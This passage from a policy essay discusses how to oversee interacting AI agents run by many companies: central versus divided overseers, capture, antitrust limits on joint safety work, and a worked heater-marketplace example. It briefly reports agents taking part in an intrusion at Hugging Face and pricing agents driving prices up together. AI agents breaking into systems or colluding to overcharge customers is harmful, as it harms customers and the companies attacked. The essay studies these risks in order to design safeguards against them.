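Baronchelli would give different institutions different powers. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought only a single sovereign could prevent disorder. Baronchelli thinks a few platforms are more likely to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. His test is whether a person harmed by many agents together can reach someone with the authority to fix it. Today, a customer who overpays for a heater would probably find no one with that authority.

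*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) also includes accountable authority and the separation of functions among its seven principles. Törnberg proposes testing alternative institutions on matched populations of agents. These tests could show which design catches more cheating in a laboratory, but not whether the officials running it would resist pressure from a large company.

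Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, put more weight on the environment that agents share. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, ten carry on and return with a catch, and fewer boats are likely to turn back the next time. Well-behaved agents could similarly lose out to badly behaved ones, however carefully each company trains its own. This is a reason to give duties to whoever sets the rules of a market, since a deployer can't change the rewards that rival agents receive.

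Davenport's much blunter proposal, in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), is to outlaw large swarms, because he thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. His worry is reasonable, since the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion involved about 1,200 agents, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in. A limit on the number of agents is also easier to state than a definition of bad behaviour.

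But his proposed ban on large groups of agents suits a single company's dangerous experiments better than markets with many deployers. The forty heater retailers would all obey it, because each runs one agent, and the booksellers needed only two programs to push a book's price to $23 million. The ban would also have prevented OpenAI from using around 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. And somebody would still have to find out whether a hundred small groups of agents secretly belonged to the same deployer.

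### The case against a central overseer

One objection is that a body able to see which agents deal with one another, and to cut any of them off, could do more harm than the interactions it monitors. It could harass a government's critics or ruin a business without a trial. Giving access to the records and the power to suspend agents to different people reduces this risk. If Baronchelli is right about the platforms, leaving the job undone would still leave power concentrated, but in private hands and with fewer rights of appeal.

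Companies might also capture the overseer by supplying its experts, offering its staff better jobs or flooding it with technical arguments. Tomašev and colleagues also consider capture by a powerful group of AI agents. They think some central enforcement is necessary, and want safeguards that keep the enforcers accountable. Several small overseers aren't automatically safer, since a giant company can afford more lawyers than any of them. But capturing them all unnoticed is harder than capturing one, provided they publish their decisions and can criticise one another.

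A central body is also a single point of failure, and November's ground stop showed how much one faulty network can disrupt. This objection is decisive against routing every transaction through an overseer. It is weaker against an overseer that receives copies of records, because trade could continue while the overseer's computers were down. But nobody would be watching during an outage, and an attacker might wait for one, so marketplaces should keep their own automatic limits.

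Some evidence supports the worry about slower innovation. The Consolidated Audit Trail, the SEC's database of share orders, had an initial 2025 budget more than four times the running cost the SEC had predicted. Companies still rarely connect their agents on purpose, and expensive rules could discourage useful experiments or protect large firms that can afford to comply. Reid and colleagues still argue for starting early, because shared infrastructure is cheaper to build while these environments are forming and may be impossible to add once agents operate at scale. Early rules could address both concerns by requiring only inexpensive measures, such as identifiers and incident reports, until there is more evidence of harm.

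A distant official may not know enough. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, and that no central planner could gather it all. A marketplace's staff may know that heater prices jump at every first frost, while a national overseer may mistake the jump for an emergency. But local staff can't see that the same jump is happening at three marketplaces at once, or that it began before the frost. So local staff should judge what is normal for their market, and somebody else should compare the markets.

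Together, these objections make a strong case against giving one body all the data, all the powers and the final say, but a much weaker case against giving one body a duty to find gaps and get someone else to fill them.

### Would antitrust law get in the way?

If the overseer is a joint body of AI companies, its members will have to cooperate with competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law on agreements, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but they usually weigh the benefits of other agreements against the harm to competition. A company that loses a private antitrust suit must normally pay three times the plaintiff's losses, so companies have good reason to be cautious about joining.

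The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the companies do together. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. OpenAI and Hugging Face probably would not have harmed customers by exchanging evidence of the July intrusion sooner. Sharing current prices, or agreeing to cut off the same deployer, is far riskier.

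The present dispute is about another kind of agreement, one to slow down AI development. On 18 September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. Their main evidence, as described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

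The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The case therefore has little bearing on whether companies may report harmful agents to a public overseer. It could still make companies more cautious about any joint safety work, especially if the court treats a public exchange of statements as evidence of an agreement.

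Amodei anticipated this problem, and his essay asked the government to mediate such talks or at least make them possible. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to do this through Congress. The companies' requests for protection have met with suspicion. The Trump administration called them an attempt to dig a moat against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

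Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a narrower measure, a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies can already cooperate in several ways, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. For instance, they can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether existing antitrust law already allows safety cooperation or regulators need to give clearer guidance.

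In *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that AI companies need not wait for the federal government to act before they cooperate on safety. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this protection to North Carolina's dental board, which had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, because most of its members were practising dentists and the state didn't actively supervise it. AI companies would probably be denied the protection too if a state let them police agents without checking their decisions.

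This gives public oversight a practical advantage. If the law requires each company to report separately to a regulator, the companies don't have to agree with one another. The regulator can warn them about an attack without passing on their prices or customer lists. A joint body could still match technical evidence of intrusions, which its members know most about and can share with little antitrust risk.

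### One marketplace, two designs

Suppose 300 companies let their AI agents trade household goods on one European marketplace. In a central design, a new public authority holds nearly all the powers to oversee the agents' interactions. In a divided design, the marketplace runs the daily monitoring, while public bodies set the limits and judge disputes.

| Task | Central design | Divided design |
| --- | --- | --- |
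| Identify each agent's deployer | The authority keeps a register | The marketplace checks, and an auditor tests a sample |
| Collect records | The authority receives them all | The marketplace keeps them and sends totals to the consumer regulator |
| Set limits on price rises | The authority | The consumer regulator, with advice from an AI institute |
| Slow trading | The authority orders it | The marketplace does it automatically |
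| Keep trading slow for more than an hour | The authority | The consumer regulator must confirm |
| Investigate and punish | The authority | The consumer or competition regulator |
| Hear appeals | A panel within the authority, then a court | An independent adjudicator, then a court |
| Compare with other marketplaces | The authority | A committee of regulators |

One cold morning, the heater agents start pushing one another's prices up by 3% an hour. The limit is a rise of 20%, so a €50 heater reaches it at €60, after:

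ln(1.2) ÷ ln(1.03) ≈ 6.2 hours

In the divided design, the marketplace's software slows price changes at that moment. If the central authority needs four more hours to check the alarm and issue an order, the price reaches about €68. This advantage comes from the automatic rule, not from dividing the work, so a central authority should require marketplaces to install the same rule in advance.

The more lasting difference is who chooses the limit. The marketplace takes a commission on every sale and might prefer a limit of 50%, which the price would not reach for almost 14 hours. If the consumer regulator sets the limit, the marketplace still acts quickly but can't decide how much overcharging to tolerate. A heater seller who thinks the slowdown was a mistake can also appeal to somebody who didn't order it. In the central design, the authority's staff would hear the first appeal against their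 colleagues' decision.

The divided design has more places where a message can get lost, as FirstEnergy's neighbours found in Ohio. The marketplace might assume the regulator had seen the alarm, while the regulator assumed the marketplace had dealt with it. The rules should therefore require the marketplace to notify a named official within minutes and to end the slowdown after an hour if nobody confirms it. The time limit protects sellers from a slowdown that everyone has forgotten, but it has a real drawback, because prices will start rising again if the official is asleep.

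The central authority has a clearer advantage if the same retailers also sell on two other marketplaces, because it can slow all three at once. Under the divided design, agents could keep raising prices on the marketplace with the loosest limit, and agents elsewhere might copy them. The committee would have to set a common limit before winter, because it could not arrange one in an afternoon.

For this marketplace, the divided design still looks better, because the operator already has the records and controls, and a new authority would spend years and a lot of money acquiring its own. But someone who has paid €60 for a €50 heater needs one complaints address, so that they don't have to work out which of five bodies to approach. Whoever answers it should have to pass the complaint to the right body and tell the customer what happened.
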